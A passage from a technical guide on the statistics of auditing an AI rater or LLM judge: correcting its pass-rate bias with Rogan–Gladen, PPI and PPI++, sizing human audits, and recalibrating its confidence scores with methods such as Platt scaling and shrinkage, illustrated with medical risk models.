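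Adding 20,000 verdicts makes the estimate worse because the Rogan–Gladen formula uses the audited cases only to learn about the rater. It doesn't use the share of those cases that were correct, 78%, which is a direct estimate of overall accuracy. For a random audit, the variance of the formula's estimate is (1 − ρ²)/ρ² times that of the audit average, where ρ is the correlation between the rater's verdicts and the truth. The formula therefore has a lower variance than the audit average only when ρ is above about 0.71, and this rater's ρ is 0.68.

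Ignoring the audited share does help when accuracy changes between the audited cases and the new ones. Suppose that next month only 60% of the answers are correct, but the rater treats correct and wrong answers just as before. Its pass rate falls to 69%, and the old values of s and a still give (0.69 − 0.30)/0.65 = 60%. Subtracting last month's two-point bias would give 67%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows this by simulation. With the true accuracy of the new cases fixed at 50%, the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased as the accuracy of the audited cases varied from 25% to 75%, while the audit average and other corrections did not. But the method requires s and a to stay the same, and they changed in Fiedler's simulations, described earlier.

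### Prediction-powered inference

The formula for prediction-powered inference, or PPI, is:

estimate = judge's average over all cases + (audit average − judge's average over the audited cases).

In the audit above, the rater passed 161 of the 200 answers, or 80.5%, and the auditors found 78% correct. The rater's pass rate was 2.5 points too high, so PPI lowers the raw 82% to 79.5%.

The rater passed 82% of all the answers but only 80.5% of the audited ones, which suggests that the audit happened to draw slightly worse answers than average. Equivalently, then, PPI corrects for this by adding the 1.5-point difference to the audit average of 78%.

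Lee and Kim (2026) point out in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* that survey statisticians have long known this method as the difference estimator. If the audit is random, a bad judge adds variance but not bias. When the judge labels far more cases than are audited, the variance of PPI is the variance of (truth − judge's label) divided by n. If truth and label are each either right or wrong, this equals (disagreement rate − the judge's squared bias)/n. For the rater that gives (0.10 − 0.0004)/n, compared with 0.16/n for the audit average, so PPI reaches the same precision with 38% fewer audited answers.

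PPI makes the estimate less precise when the system is more accurate and the judge slightly worse. If a system is right 90% of the time, the audit average has a variance of 0.09/n. With a judge that disagrees with the auditors on 15% of cases, PPI has a variance of at least 0.1275/n, so the overseer would need at least 42% more audited cases than without a judge for the same precision.

PPI++ deals with this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

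estimate = audit average + λ × (judge's average over all cases − judge's average over the audited cases).

Setting λ to 0 gives the audit average, and setting it to 1 gives PPI. The best λ is the covariance between judge and truth divided by the variance of the judge's labels (slightly less if unaudited cases are scarce). In Lee and Kim's derivation, PPI fits a regression with only an intercept, which shifts every machine label by the same amount. PPI++ adds a slope. For the rater, the best λ is 0.70. Calculated from the audit above, it would be about 0.76, which gives an estimate of 79.1%.

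At the best λ, the variance is 1 − ρ² times that of the audit average, so the squared correlation, ρ², is the share of audited cases that the judge can save. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, use ρ² to rank automatic scores for machine translation. For comparing two systems, the relevant correlation is between the difference in their human scores and the difference in their automatic scores. A judge whose scores correlate negatively with people's can also save labels, since λ can be negative.

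The table below compares the methods on the running example. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, and the last column applies the s²/b² rule to each method.

| Method | Estimate from this audit | Typical error with 200 audited answers | Audited answers needed to break even with the raw figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 82.0% | 2.0 points (all bias) | – |
| Audit average | 78.0% | 2.8 points | 400 |
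| Rogan–Gladen | 80.3% | 3.1 points | 473 |
| PPI | 79.5% | 2.2 points | 249 |
| PPI++ | 79.1% | 2.1 points | about 230 |

With 200 audited answers, none of the corrections improves on the raw figure on average. The rater's two kinds of mistake happen to cancel almost completely, leaving a bias of two points, which is hard to beat. The overseer can't know this without an audit, and the mistakes may not cancel as well in next month's mix of answers.

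### How many audited cases PPI++ needs

The overseer has to estimate λ, usually from the same few audited cases used to compute the audit average. The guarantee that PPI++ never does worse than human labels alone holds only as the number of audited cases grows without limit. In a small audit, the estimate of λ can be very inaccurate, and that error adds variance.

Mani and colleagues worked out how much, treating the supply of machine labels as unlimited. For data that follow the normal (Gaussian) curve, the answer is simple. PPI++ has a lower variance than the audit average only if the size of the correlation exceeds

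1/√(n − 2).

That is for the version that uses all the audited cases both to estimate λ and to calculate the final figure. The alternative is cross-fitting, which splits the audited cases into two halves, estimates λ on one half and applies it to the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. Cross-fitting keeps the estimate unbiased, but each λ comes from half as many cases, so the correlation has to exceed

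1/√(n/2 − 2).

With a correlation of 0.3, PPI++ needs at least 14 audited cases without cross-fitting, or at least 27 with it. With a correlation of 0.1, it needs more than 102 without cross-fitting, or more than 204 with it.

An overseer who uses PPI++ too early loses little precision. If the machine labels are pure noise, the variance rises by a factor of 1 + 1/(n − 1), or 1 + 2/(n − 2) with cross-fitting. With 20 audited cases, that is like losing one or two of them. The larger danger is believing that the judge has made the audit more precise when it hasn't.

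The formula for normal data is also too optimistic for right-or-wrong labels. Mani and colleagues' general result, which doesn't assume any particular distribution, implies that cross-fitted PPI++ does worse than the audit average whenever the expected squared error in the estimated covariance is larger than the squared covariance. If nearly all the labels are "right", the covariance estimate depends on a handful of wrong cases and varies widely between audits.

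The exact formula roughly doubles the thresholds in the example. When the overseer uses the rater's verdicts to estimate the share of correct answers, the correlation is 0.68. At that correlation, the overseer needs 9 audited cases under the normal formula and about 17 under the exact one.

The overseer may also want to estimate the rater's own accuracy, using its stated confidence as the machine label. For the two confidence groups from the previous section, the correlation between confidence and being right is one third. The normal formula gives 23 cases and the exact one about 46. Even a very large audit would save only a ninth of the labels this way, and stratifying the audit by confidence saves as many without having to estimate λ.

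Mani and colleagues found a similar gap on real data when they repeatedly drew small samples from a dataset with machine labels from AlphaFold, the protein-structure system. The correlation was 0.81, for which the normal formula puts the thresholds for PPI++ to beat the audit average at 4 cases without cross-fitting and 8 with it. The observed thresholds were about 10 and 20 cases. Doubling the normal formula's answer seems a reasonable precaution for a planner who can only guess the correlation.

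Skipping cross-fitting generally gave smaller errors in these experiments, but it makes confidence intervals too narrow. The usual variance estimate treats λ as if it were known in advance. Mani and colleagues proved that this estimate is always smaller than the estimated variance of the audit average, even when the true variance is larger. In the AlphaFold experiment with 20 labelled cases, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

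Plain PPI has no λ to estimate, so it has no threshold of this kind. For a given judge, it is either more precise than the audit average at every sample size or less precise at every sample size. An overseer who audits every month can get the same property by fixing λ from earlier months' audits, since the estimate is unbiased for any λ chosen in advance. If the judge's behaviour has changed since then, the estimate will be less precise than it would be with the best λ, but still unbiased.

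An overseer with no past audits must make an assumption about the judge. Mani and colleagues illustrate this with right-or-wrong labels and a range of plausible judge accuracies. No single method was best over the whole range with 20 labels, but PPI++ was best throughout it with 50.

### When the audit finds no disagreements

Financial auditors had trouble with confidence intervals for these estimators long before anyone applied them to AI. An auditor who checks a sample of accounts compares each recorded amount with the correct amount, averages the differences and uses that average to adjust the book total. This is the difference estimator, with the company's recorded amounts as the labels that are easy to get but may be wrong.

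Most of the differences are zero. According to *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a survey of the field, one study of 55 sets of accounts receivable found a median error rate of 2.4%, so a typical sample of 100 items would contain about two errors. The firm that supplied those datasets had picked them because they had plenty of errors. If a sample contains no errors, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the interval has zero width, which amounts to claiming certainty from a small sample.

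Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells raised the problem with statisticians in 1963. He and Frederick Stephan of Princeton had already devised a method that did not rely on the normal curve and still gave a sensible limit when a sample contained no errors. Neter and Loebbecke later studied how the common estimators perform on accounting data in *Behavior of major statistical estimators in sampling accounting populations* (1975), with support from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and another firm, Touche Ross.

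PPI has the same problem when the judge is good. Suppose a judge disagrees with the auditors on 2.4% of cases and the overseer audits 30. The audit has a 48% chance of containing no disagreements, in which case PPI returns the raw figure with a standard error of almost zero.

The zero-error formula from the previous section gives a more realistic margin of error. After 30 cases without a disagreement, the disagreement rate could still be as high as 9.5%. The raw figure can't be off by more than the disagreement rate, because each point of bias requires at least one point of disagreement. The overseer can therefore report the raw figure as accurate to within 9.5 points, at 95% confidence. This margin is wide, but narrowing it with only 30 cases would require further assumptions.

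### High agreement and poor discrimination

People usually describe an LLM judge by how often it agrees with humans. This number can badly mislead an overseer who is deciding whether using a judge will reduce how many cases need auditing.

In Choi and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 marked GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, and its verdicts were right 84% of the time. Yet correcting the score it gave with the Rogan–Gladen formula would take four times as many human labels as a direct audit. Most of the 84% comes from the quality of GPT-5.5's answers. GPT-5.5 gets 80.54% of these questions right, so a judge that passed every answer without reading it would be right just as often.

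GPT-5.5 had a similar agreement rate, 89%, when it graded answers from Llama-3.1-8B. This pairing was the best of the 56 and needed 31% fewer human labels than a direct audit. Llama-3.1-8B is a small and much weaker model, so a judge can't do well on its answers by marking nearly all of them correct.

Only 6 of the 56 pairings saved labels on MMLU-Pro, and none did on MMMU-Pro. GPT-5.5 passed 84.4% of the correct answers there but also 40.2% of the wrong ones. This discrimination gap of only 0.442 multiplies the variance by about five.

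A judge's agreement rate is an equally poor measure of its bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge with an agreement rate of r can overstate or understate a model's score by as much as 1 − r. With 85% agreement, one model's score could be 15 points too high and another's 15 points too low, so their uncorrected ranking is certain to be right only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points. The best models often differ by a few points, so ranking them reliably on agreement alone would require a rate above 99% for every model.

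They also describe a case in which the judge ranks models in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy. The judge scores each model by how often its answers to a set of two-option questions match the judge's own. Every model correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right, and some that the judge gets wrong. A more accurate model therefore disagrees with the judge more often and gets a lower score.

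### How far a judge can reduce the audit

Choi and colleagues' count favors the judge in one way, because they assume that the overseer can choose how many correct and how many wrong answers to label. For the running example, the best division of 200 labels would include about 69 wrong answers. Only a fifth of the answers are wrong, so the auditors would have to check about 345 to find that many, and the count leaves out the extra checking.

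But the count is also specific to the Rogan–Gladen formula. In a large random audit, the variance of the PPI++ estimate is ρ² times that of the Rogan–Gladen estimate. By the relation given earlier, a pairing that needs four times as many labels under Rogan–Gladen has a squared correlation of at most 0.2, so PPI++ could save up to a fifth of the labels with the same judge. The 6 in 56 result is therefore strong evidence against spending the audit budget only on measuring s and a. It is weaker evidence against using judges at all, though a saving of a fifth or less is small.

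Whether a judge saves money also depends on what it costs to run. For the six successful pairings, Choi and colleagues calculated the break-even cost of a human label, above which the judge saves money, at October 2026 prices. It ranged from about $0.09 for GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B to $21.55 for a pairing that barely saved any labels. If human labels cost a dollar each, four of the six pairings would save money.

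*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* maps out where the Rogan–Gladen correction beats human labels alone. Take a judge that is equally good at recognising correct and wrong answers, and is right a share c of the time. In a large audit, the correction has the lower variance if the true accuracy lies within

√(1/2 − 1/(4(2c − 1)²))

of one half. There is no such range at all unless c is above about 85%. A judge that is right 90% of the time helps when the true accuracy is between 17% and 83%, and one that is right 95% of the time helps between 6% and 94%. A very accurate system is hard to improve on because its audit average already varies so little.

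The paper tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. None was good enough to improve on using human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. The task seems to matter at least as much as the judge, so an overseer shouldn't assume that savings measured on one kind of answer will carry over to another.

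Dorner and colleagues proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge produces. The proof covers right-or-wrong verdicts, and a slightly weaker version covers graded ones.

The half can be derived from an example in which a model is right 90% of the time and a judge's verdicts on it are also right 90% of the time. The judge would be most useful if it caught all the model's mistakes. Its own mistakes would then all be false alarms, equal in number to the model's mistakes, so half of the answers it rejects would be correct. The squared correlation in this best case is 0.44, and it approaches one half as both error rates shrink.

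People most want to know the accuracy of the newest and strongest models, but it is hard to find a judge better than those models. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on the benchmarks MMLU and MT-Bench, using a judge rarely saved more than half of the human labels, and did so only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The best pairing in Choi and colleagues' data fits this pattern. An overseer who audits a new frontier model should plan for at least half as many human labels as a direct audit would take, and probably more.

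### Removing bias is easier than adding precision

A judge's bias is a single number, and every audited case helps to estimate it. To make the overall accuracy estimate more precise, the judge has to tell good cases from bad ones, and human labels can't give it that ability.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) studied the two separately in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*. Their figures don't transfer directly to LLM judges because they worked with "digital twins", language models that answer surveys in place of particular people. But the same statistics apply, and the contrast between the two is unusually clear.

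One of their tests looked at how much American Democrats and Republicans exaggerate each other's hostility. The human answers showed gaps of about 24 to 38 points. Before correction, GPT-4.1-mini's estimates were off by 46.6 points on average. Correcting them with 25 human labels reduced the average error to 15.0 points, and using 500 labels reduced it to 3.5. Llama 3.1 8B's average error fell from 75.5 points to 18.2 with 25 labels and 6.6 with 500.

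Much of this improvement probably has little to do with the models. Five of the six models had raw errors between 20 and 75 points, but with 25 labels all five had errors between 14.5 and 18.2 points. The remaining error looks like the ordinary sampling error of 25 human answers. The sixth model, Llama 4 Scout, was still off by 29.5 points after 500 labels. Wang and colleagues estimated the correction on one group of respondents and applied it to predictions for another, and for this model the correction evidently did not work on the second group.

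Precision hardly improved. When Wang and colleagues estimated λ from the available labels, as an overseer would have to, the variance was often higher than with human labels alone. When they set λ using the complete human data, which an overseer wouldn't have, the largest reduction in variance was 6.9%.

The other test covered 12 classic experiments on judgment, with twins built from more than 500 survey answers per person. In the experiment on framing effects, the twins' average effect was close to the human one (0.94 standard deviations against 0.76). But the correlation between twins and people within each condition was 0.003, so the twins gave essentially no information about which people would answer differently from the rest.

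Machine labels can replace a given share of the human labels only if the squared correlation exceeds that share, even when the supply of machine labels is unlimited. Replacing a tenth therefore requires a correlation of at least 0.32. The highest of the 12 correlations was 0.26. In 500 simulated studies for each experiment, the twins never made up for a missing tenth of the original human sample.

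An overseer who hopes to shrink future audits should therefore estimate the correlation first, but a small audit gives an imprecise estimate. If 50 audited cases show a correlation of 0.3, the 95% interval under the normal approximation runs from about 0.02 to 0.53. Using the judge might then reduce the number of labels needed by anywhere from almost nothing to 28%.

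## Recalibrating the AI's stated confidence

Correcting a monthly total doesn't change the individual confidence scores. Someone looking up a verdict may still see 98% beside it, although verdicts with that score are right only 95% of the time. Recalibration uses the audited cases to replace each stated confidence with a figure that better matches how often such verdicts are right. The overseer can do this by fitting one number or dozens, but each additional number requires more audited cases to estimate.

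### From a single shift to a flexible curve

Most recalibration methods work on log odds instead of probabilities. A stated confidence of s has log odds of

L = ln(s / (1 − s)),

which is 0 for 50%, 2.20 for 90% and 2.94 for 95%. Changing L and then converting back, with 1/(1 + e^(−L)), always gives a result between 0% and 100%. Subtracting five points from a stated confidence of 3% does not.

| Method | New score | Numbers to fit |
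|---|---|---|
| Leave the scores alone | L | 0 |
| Shift | L + a | 1 |
| Temperature scaling | L / T | 1 |
| Shift and stretch (Platt scaling) | a + bL | 2 |
| Refit the whole model | a + b₁x₁ + … + b_q x_q | q + 1 |
| Histogram binning | share of right verdicts in each band of confidence | one per band |
| Isotonic regression | a rising staircase | roughly one per step |

A shift moves every score in the same direction. For the rater that always gives 95%, a shift of −0.75 lowers the score to 90%. Temperature scaling instead moves scores towards 50% if T is above 1, and away from 50% if T is below 1. It suits a judge that picks the better of two answers, because the judge's confidence in its pick can't sensibly fall below 50%. But it leaves a score of exactly 50% unchanged, so it can't correct a judge that gives 50% to answers that are right 20% of the time.

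Platt scaling combines a shift with a stretch, so it includes temperature scaling, which only stretches, as a special case. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found temperature scaling generally ineffective and concluded that there was little reason to use it when Platt scaling was available. But it used large training sets, where fitting a second parameter adds almost no estimation error.

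A full refit discards the original model's weights and fits a new weight b to each feature x of a case, such as its topic or length.

The last two methods assume no particular formula. Histogram binning sorts the cases into bands of stated confidence and replaces every score in a band with the share of the audited verdicts in that band that were right. Isotonic regression orders the audited cases by confidence and merges neighbouring groups whenever the more confident group is less accurate. It stops when accuracy never falls as confidence rises.

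These flexible methods can go badly wrong at the top of the scale, where audited mistakes are rare. Suppose an audit includes 80 of the rater's high-confidence verdicts, four of which are wrong, and that confidence is unrelated to accuracy within this group. On average, about a fifth of the group will have a higher score than the most confident audited mistake. Isotonic regression gives all of these verdicts a confidence of 100%. That would be about 3,200 of the rater's verdicts a month, of which about 160 are wrong.

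The extra flexibility may also gain little. In the code revision tests, replacing Platt scaling with binning or isotonic regression changed the calibration error by no more than 0.03. (Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of confidence.)

### What each fitted number costs

We can compare these methods by their average log loss. The log loss of a verdict is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rater assigned to what actually happened. A rater that always assigns its verdicts a 95% probability of being right has a log loss of 0.05 when it is right and 3.00 when it is wrong. If it is right 90% of the time, its average log loss is 0.346. Assigning 90% every time would lower this to 0.325. We call the difference D, so D = 0.0207 is the log loss that perfect recalibration would remove.

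The overseer has to estimate the right score from the audit, and the estimate will be a little off. Near the best value of a fitted number, a miss of d raises the log loss by about ½Id², where I measures how sharply the loss curves. An estimate from n cases has a variance of about 1/(nI). The average cost of the miss is therefore ½I × 1/(nI), or 1/(2n), because the curvature cancels out. Each fitted number costs the same, whatever it represents, so k of them add about k/(2n) to the average log loss on new cases. Recalibration is better on average than leaving the scores alone if

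k/(2n) < D, or in other words n > k/(2D).

The fitted recalibration partly follows random noise in the audited cases, so it looks better than perfect recalibration by about k/(2n) on those cases and does worse by about the same amount on new ones. An overseer who measures the improvement on the cases used for fitting will therefore overstate the improvement on new cases by k/n on average.

For a shift in the running example, the break-even number is 1/(2 × 0.0207), or about 24 audited cases. The earlier figure of 36 was higher because it used squared error, which treats five points too high and five points too low alike. Log loss depends on ratios, so it heavily penalises a rater that states 95% confidence but is right 90% of the time, because that rater makes twice as many errors as its stated confidence implies. If the rater stated 85% instead, and so was five points underconfident, the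 break-even number would be 46. Log loss is the better guide when the difference between 99% and 99.9% matters, and squared error is better when people will mostly add up or average the scores.

The formula fails if the audit finds no errors, which happens 8% of the time with 24 cases. The fitted confidence is then 100%, and one later mistake makes the log loss infinite. Adding half a right verdict and half a wrong one to the audit, as Choi and colleagues did with their pilots, prevents this. An exact calculation with that adjustment gives a break-even number of 23, so the formula is accurate enough here.

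More accurate systems need larger audits. If three systems are wrong 40%, 10% and 2% of the time, and each states half its true error rate, the break-even numbers for a shift are about 5, 24 and 128 cases. Each of those audits contains about two or three errors.

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, saw the same pattern when they recalibrated language models' confidence in their answers to maths problems. Isotonic regression often worked with as few as 50 random examples. But for Llama-3.1-8B, the method needed fewer examples on the hard dataset GSMHard, where the model was right 35% of the time, than on GSM8K and SVAMP, where it was right about 82% of the time. Small random samples from the easier datasets contained mostly confident, correct answers, which gave little evidence of overconfidence.

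The formula also helps to choose between methods. The table applies it to the rater's two confidence groups, assuming that every verdict has its group's average score (83% in the group where 70% are right, and 98% in the group where 95% are right). It shows what each method would achieve with unlimited data and how many cases the method needs to improve on the original scores. The last row is a refit with eight fitted numbers that makes no further correction.

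| Method | New scores (low, high) | Log loss removed | Cases to break even | Cases for a 5% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 76%, 94% | 0.0211 | 24 | 91 |
| Shift | 68%, 96% | 0.0228 | 22 | 84 |
| Shift and stretch | 70%, 95% | 0.0233 | 43 | 129 |
| Eight-number refit | 70%, 95% | 0.0233 | 172 | 334 |

An overseer with 200 audited cases could use any of these methods and expect to do better than with the original scores, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the shift. Adding the stretch reduces log loss by only another 0.0004, so fitting this second number isn't expected to improve on the shift alone until the audit reaches about 1,160 cases. Each method should therefore have to do better than the next simplest one, as well as better than the original scores.

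### Letting the evidence decide how much to refit

The overseer doesn't know D, so they can't look up the best method in a table like this one. Doctors face a similar choice when they take a risk model from one hospital to another. *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2016) proposed a series of tests for making that choice.

Each test compares two versions of the model by their likelihood ratio statistic, which is twice the reduction in total log loss on the new cases. If the larger version has k extra numbers and no real advantage, the statistic averages k through luck alone. The user sets a significance level, usually 5%, and goes through three steps:

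1. Test the full refit against the original model. If the refit isn't significantly better, keep the original and stop.
2. Test the full refit against the shift. If the refit isn't significantly better, use the shift and stop.
3. Test the full refit against the shift and stretch. If the refit isn't significantly better, use the shift and stretch. Otherwise, use the refit.

The procedure changes the original model only if the full refit passes the opening test. This keeps the false alarm rate close to the chosen level, whereas testing each update separately against the original would give a correct model several chances to be wrongly rejected. In simulations where the original model was correct, the procedure changed it 5% to 8% of the time, with higher rates in smaller samples.

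Vergouwe and colleagues tried the procedure on three medical models. One used seven measurements to predict whether a prostate cancer was indolent (unlikely to cause harm). Its developers had fitted it to 409 clinical patients, 20% of whom had indolent cancer. In a new group of 278 men from a screening programme, 49% had indolent cancer, and the model's predictions were far too low. The full refit easily beat the original model, with a statistic of 326 for eight fitted numbers. But its statistic against the shift was only 7.3 for seven extra numbers, almost exactly what chance would produce, so the procedure selected the shift.

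Adopting the full refit would have been a mistake. Its calibration slope was 0.86 after Vergouwe and colleagues corrected for fitting and evaluating it on the same patients. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low. With only the first 100 patients, the slope was 0.76. Someone who compared the refit only with the original model would have seen a highly significant improvement and adopted it.

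In the second example, the model predicted death within six months of a brain injury. In 822 new patients, its predictions were right on average but not extreme enough, with a slope of 1.25. The full refit tested better than the original model only after about 620 patients, and the shift and stretch only after about 660. With all 822 patients, the procedure selected the full refit. With the first 200, a full refit would have had a corrected slope of 0.82.

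The third model predicted serious bacterial infections in children with fever. It was already nearly right when tested on 2,019 new children, but the procedure still selected the full refit, which raised the model's score for ranking children by risk from 0.76 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In smaller samples, the procedure kept the original model 65% of the time.

These results also give rough break-even numbers. On average the likelihood ratio statistic is k + 2nD, so subtracting k gives an estimate of 2nD. By this estimate, the full refit breaks even with the original model at about 410 patients for the brain-injury data and 1,140 children for the fever data. The tests in the brain-injury data therefore required about 1.5 times as many patients as the refit needed to be better on average.

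A judge that awards grades needs more data than one that only passes or fails answers, because each extra outcome adds numbers to fit. Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017) extended the procedure to a model that sorts pregnancies of unknown location into three outcomes, in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*. The shift had two numbers to fit, and the shift and stretch had six, nearly as many as the full refit's eight. They recommend a full refit only when every outcome has many cases. The original model's developers had data on only 12 ectopic pregnancies, the rarest of the three outcomes.

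### When the test finds nothing

The earlier objection to waiting for significance also applies to this procedure. In the two-group example, an audit of 100 cases would give a significant result about 57% of the time if the overseer tested the shift directly. If the overseer began with an eight-number refit, as closed testing requires, the chance would fall to about 27%, because the seven unneeded numbers add noise. The overseer would then keep scores that are five points too high about three times in four.

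An overseer who only wants to be better on average needs a different threshold. Recalibration breaks even when 2nD equals k, at which point the statistic averages 2k. Akaike's criterion therefore accepts k extra numbers whenever the statistic exceeds 2k. For a single shift, that threshold is 2, compared with 3.84 for the significance test. With seven extra numbers, both thresholds are about 14. With thirteen, as in the model for feverish children, the significance test has the lower threshold. The objection to the significance test is therefore strongest for the simple corrections that overseers with small audits are likely to want.

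Proving that confidence scores are bad can be much harder than improving them. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) built a test to detect when a recalibration fitted on one task fails on another. The test seldom raised false alarms, but even with 1,024 audit labels it had only a 13% chance of detecting a failure. Fitting a new temperature with 16 labels from the new task usually improved the scores.

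An overseer can avoid the all-or-nothing choice by making only part of the correction. Statisticians call this shrinkage. Suppose the estimated bias has a variance of s²/n and the overseer subtracts a fraction w of it. The average squared error is then

(1 − w)²b² + w²s²/n,

which is smallest when w = n/(n + n*), where n* is the break-even number s²/b². With 36 audited cases and a break-even number of 36, the best fraction is one half. The average squared error is then half of what the overseer would get from either the full correction or no correction at all.

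The overseer doesn't know b, so can't calculate the best fraction exactly, but a rough choice works over a wide range of biases. With 36 cases and the same variance, applying half the correction is better than applying none if the true bias is more than 2.9 points, and better than applying all of it if the bias is less than 8.7 points. Earlier audits, or results for similar systems, will often be enough to judge whether the bias probably lies in that range.

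The overseer can also estimate the fraction from the audit. A common formula, due to Hans van Houwelingen and Saskia le Cessie, is

S = 1 − k/LR,

where LR is the likelihood ratio statistic. They designed it to pull a new model's predictions towards the average, but the same idea can pull recalibrated scores back towards the originals. Suppose 5 of 50 audited verdicts are wrong and the rater always says 95%. The statistic for a shift is 2.07, well short of significance, and S is about 0.52. The significance test would leave the score at 95%, and the full shift would lower it to 90%. Applying 52% of the shift gives about 93%.

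An estimate of S from a small audit is unreliable. Pate, Martin and Riley (2026), in *Agreement between heuristic shrinkage factor and optimal shrinkage factors in logistic regression*, compared estimates of S with the best values in more than 14,000 simulated settings. The formula tended to shrink too little when the model separated high and low risks well, and too much when it separated them badly. They recommend a bootstrap estimate instead. The analyst draws many samples with replacement from the original data, refits the model on each, and measures each refitted model's calibration slope on the original data. S is the average of these slopes. In a typical setting, this estimate was off by 0.007 on average, compared with 0.032 for the formula.

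Those are averages over many datasets, and an overseer usually has only one. Pate and colleagues warn that in small samples the bootstrap estimate varies so much that it guarantees nothing for a single dataset. Earlier work they cite found a negative correlation between estimated and ideal shrinkage, which means the estimate tends to be lower for samples that need more shrinkage.

Even so, shrinkage did well in Vergouwe and colleagues' simulations. With five events for each fitted weight, the mean squared error of the prostate model's weights was 8.0 after a plain full refit, 1.0 after closed testing, 0.4 after a full refit with shrinkage, and 0.01 after closed testing with shrinkage. The methods ranked in the same order for the other two models. The original models were correct in these simulations, which favours any method that stays close to them. The advantage would be smaller on real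 data.

When the full refit has many numbers, the overseer can shrink it towards a simpler correction, such as the shift and stretch, instead of towards the original scores. Van Calster and colleagues did this by penalising any change in the weights beyond the shift and stretch, which improved calibration in their pregnancy data. For an AI rater, the overseer would apply the simple correction fully and let topic or length change a score only as far as the audit supports it.

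### Results for LLM judges

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) found in *JEV-as-a-Judge* that the same method helped on one task and did harm on others. JEV is a commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and no text. They fitted a separate temperature for each of three benchmarks, then measured log loss on other cases from the same benchmark.

| Benchmark | Judgments used for fitting | Fitted temperature | Log loss before | Log loss after |
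|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (factual errors) | 32 | 4.45 | 0.496 | 0.304 |
| JudgeBench (hard comparisons) | 32 | 2.15 | 0.449 | 0.475 |
| RewardBench (ordinary comparisons) | 64 | 0.65 | 0.192 | 0.216 |

The k/(2n) rule explains much of this. Fitting one number loses about 0.016 on average with 32 judgments and 0.008 with 64. On HaluEval the improvement was 0.192, so three judgments would have been enough to break even. On the other two benchmarks, JEV's calibration errors were only 0.03 and 0.01, which left almost nothing to gain. The actual losses there, 0.026 and 0.024, were larger than average but not extreme. If the raw scores had been perfect, losses at least that large would occur about one time in five with 32 judgments and one time in twelve with 64.

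The success on HaluEval is also less impressive than it looks, because many of the benchmark's labels are wrong. A human reviewed 26 answers that both JEV and GPT-6 had apparently misjudged, and found that the evidence didn't support the benchmark's label for 24 of them. With corrected labels, JEV was right on 95.8% of a sample of 240 answers. A temperature of 4.45 turns a stated confidence of 99% into 74%, which seems far too low for a judge this accurate. The recalibrated scores probably predict the benchmark's labels better than the correct ones. An overseer whose auditors make mistakes would have the same problem.

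Other results with few labels look more encouraging. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) recalibrated six LLM judges using 20 to 320 human labels. On average across the judges, their method and an ordinary logistic regression each improved on the raw probabilities in log loss, calibration and accuracy. This held both for grades on BigGen Bench and for choices between two answers on Chatbot Arena.

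Maia Polo and colleagues' basic model for five-level grades fits five numbers, which by the k/(2n) rule adds 0.125 to the log loss with 20 labels. For a fit on so few labels to help, the raw probabilities must have been far off. They also tried adding features such as an answer's length and tone. These could improve the predictions further, but most of the gain came from recalibrating the scores alone.

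The raw scores were also poor in Afrin and Shihab's experiments. Most of their judges were small open models, which scored answers on eight tasks ranging from arithmetic to summarisation. In the main experiment the raw probabilities had an average squared error of 0.414, while saying 50% every time would have given 0.25. With so much room for improvement, a temperature fitted to 16 labels from the new task had a harm rate of only 9%. An overseer can't count on the same result from 16 labels if the judge is already nearly calibrated.

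Platt scaling fitted on a different task did much worse, with a harm rate of 34%, though part of that may come from fitting two parameters instead of one. Afrin and Shihab also proved that no method can guarantee good calibration on a new task without either labels from that task or an assumption about how the tasks are related.

Ma and colleagues found that a calibration curve fitted on one dataset could help or hurt on another. For Llama-3.1-8B, an isotonic curve fitted on the easy dataset GSM8K reduced calibration error on GSMHard by 0.209. A curve fitted on GSMHard increased the error on GSM8K by 0.189, presumably because it assigned too little confidence to answers that were mostly right. A curve from another model, Qwen3-4B, increased Llama's error on GSM8K even more, by 0.458.

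Even without borrowing, flexible methods could worsen confidence scores that were already well calibrated. Ma and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B judge whether its own GSM8K answers were correct, and its calibration error was 0.055. Isotonic regression raised the error to 0.076, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.044.

### Better calibration does not mean better ranking

Recalibration can make every score more accurate without helping the overseer find any more errors. A shift, a temperature or a stretch with a positive b keeps the verdicts in the same order of confidence, so a review of the least confident ones covers the same cases as before.

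The usual measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so no strictly increasing adjustment can change it.

A rater can be perfectly calibrated and still useless for ranking verdicts. If 90% of verdicts are correct and the rater assigns 90% confidence to every one, its calibration error is zero but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. In the two-group example, the original, overconfident scores have an average log loss of 0.304, compared with 0.325 for a constant 90%. The original scores do better because they separate risky verdicts from safe ones, but an overseer who compared calibration error alone would choose the constant 90%.

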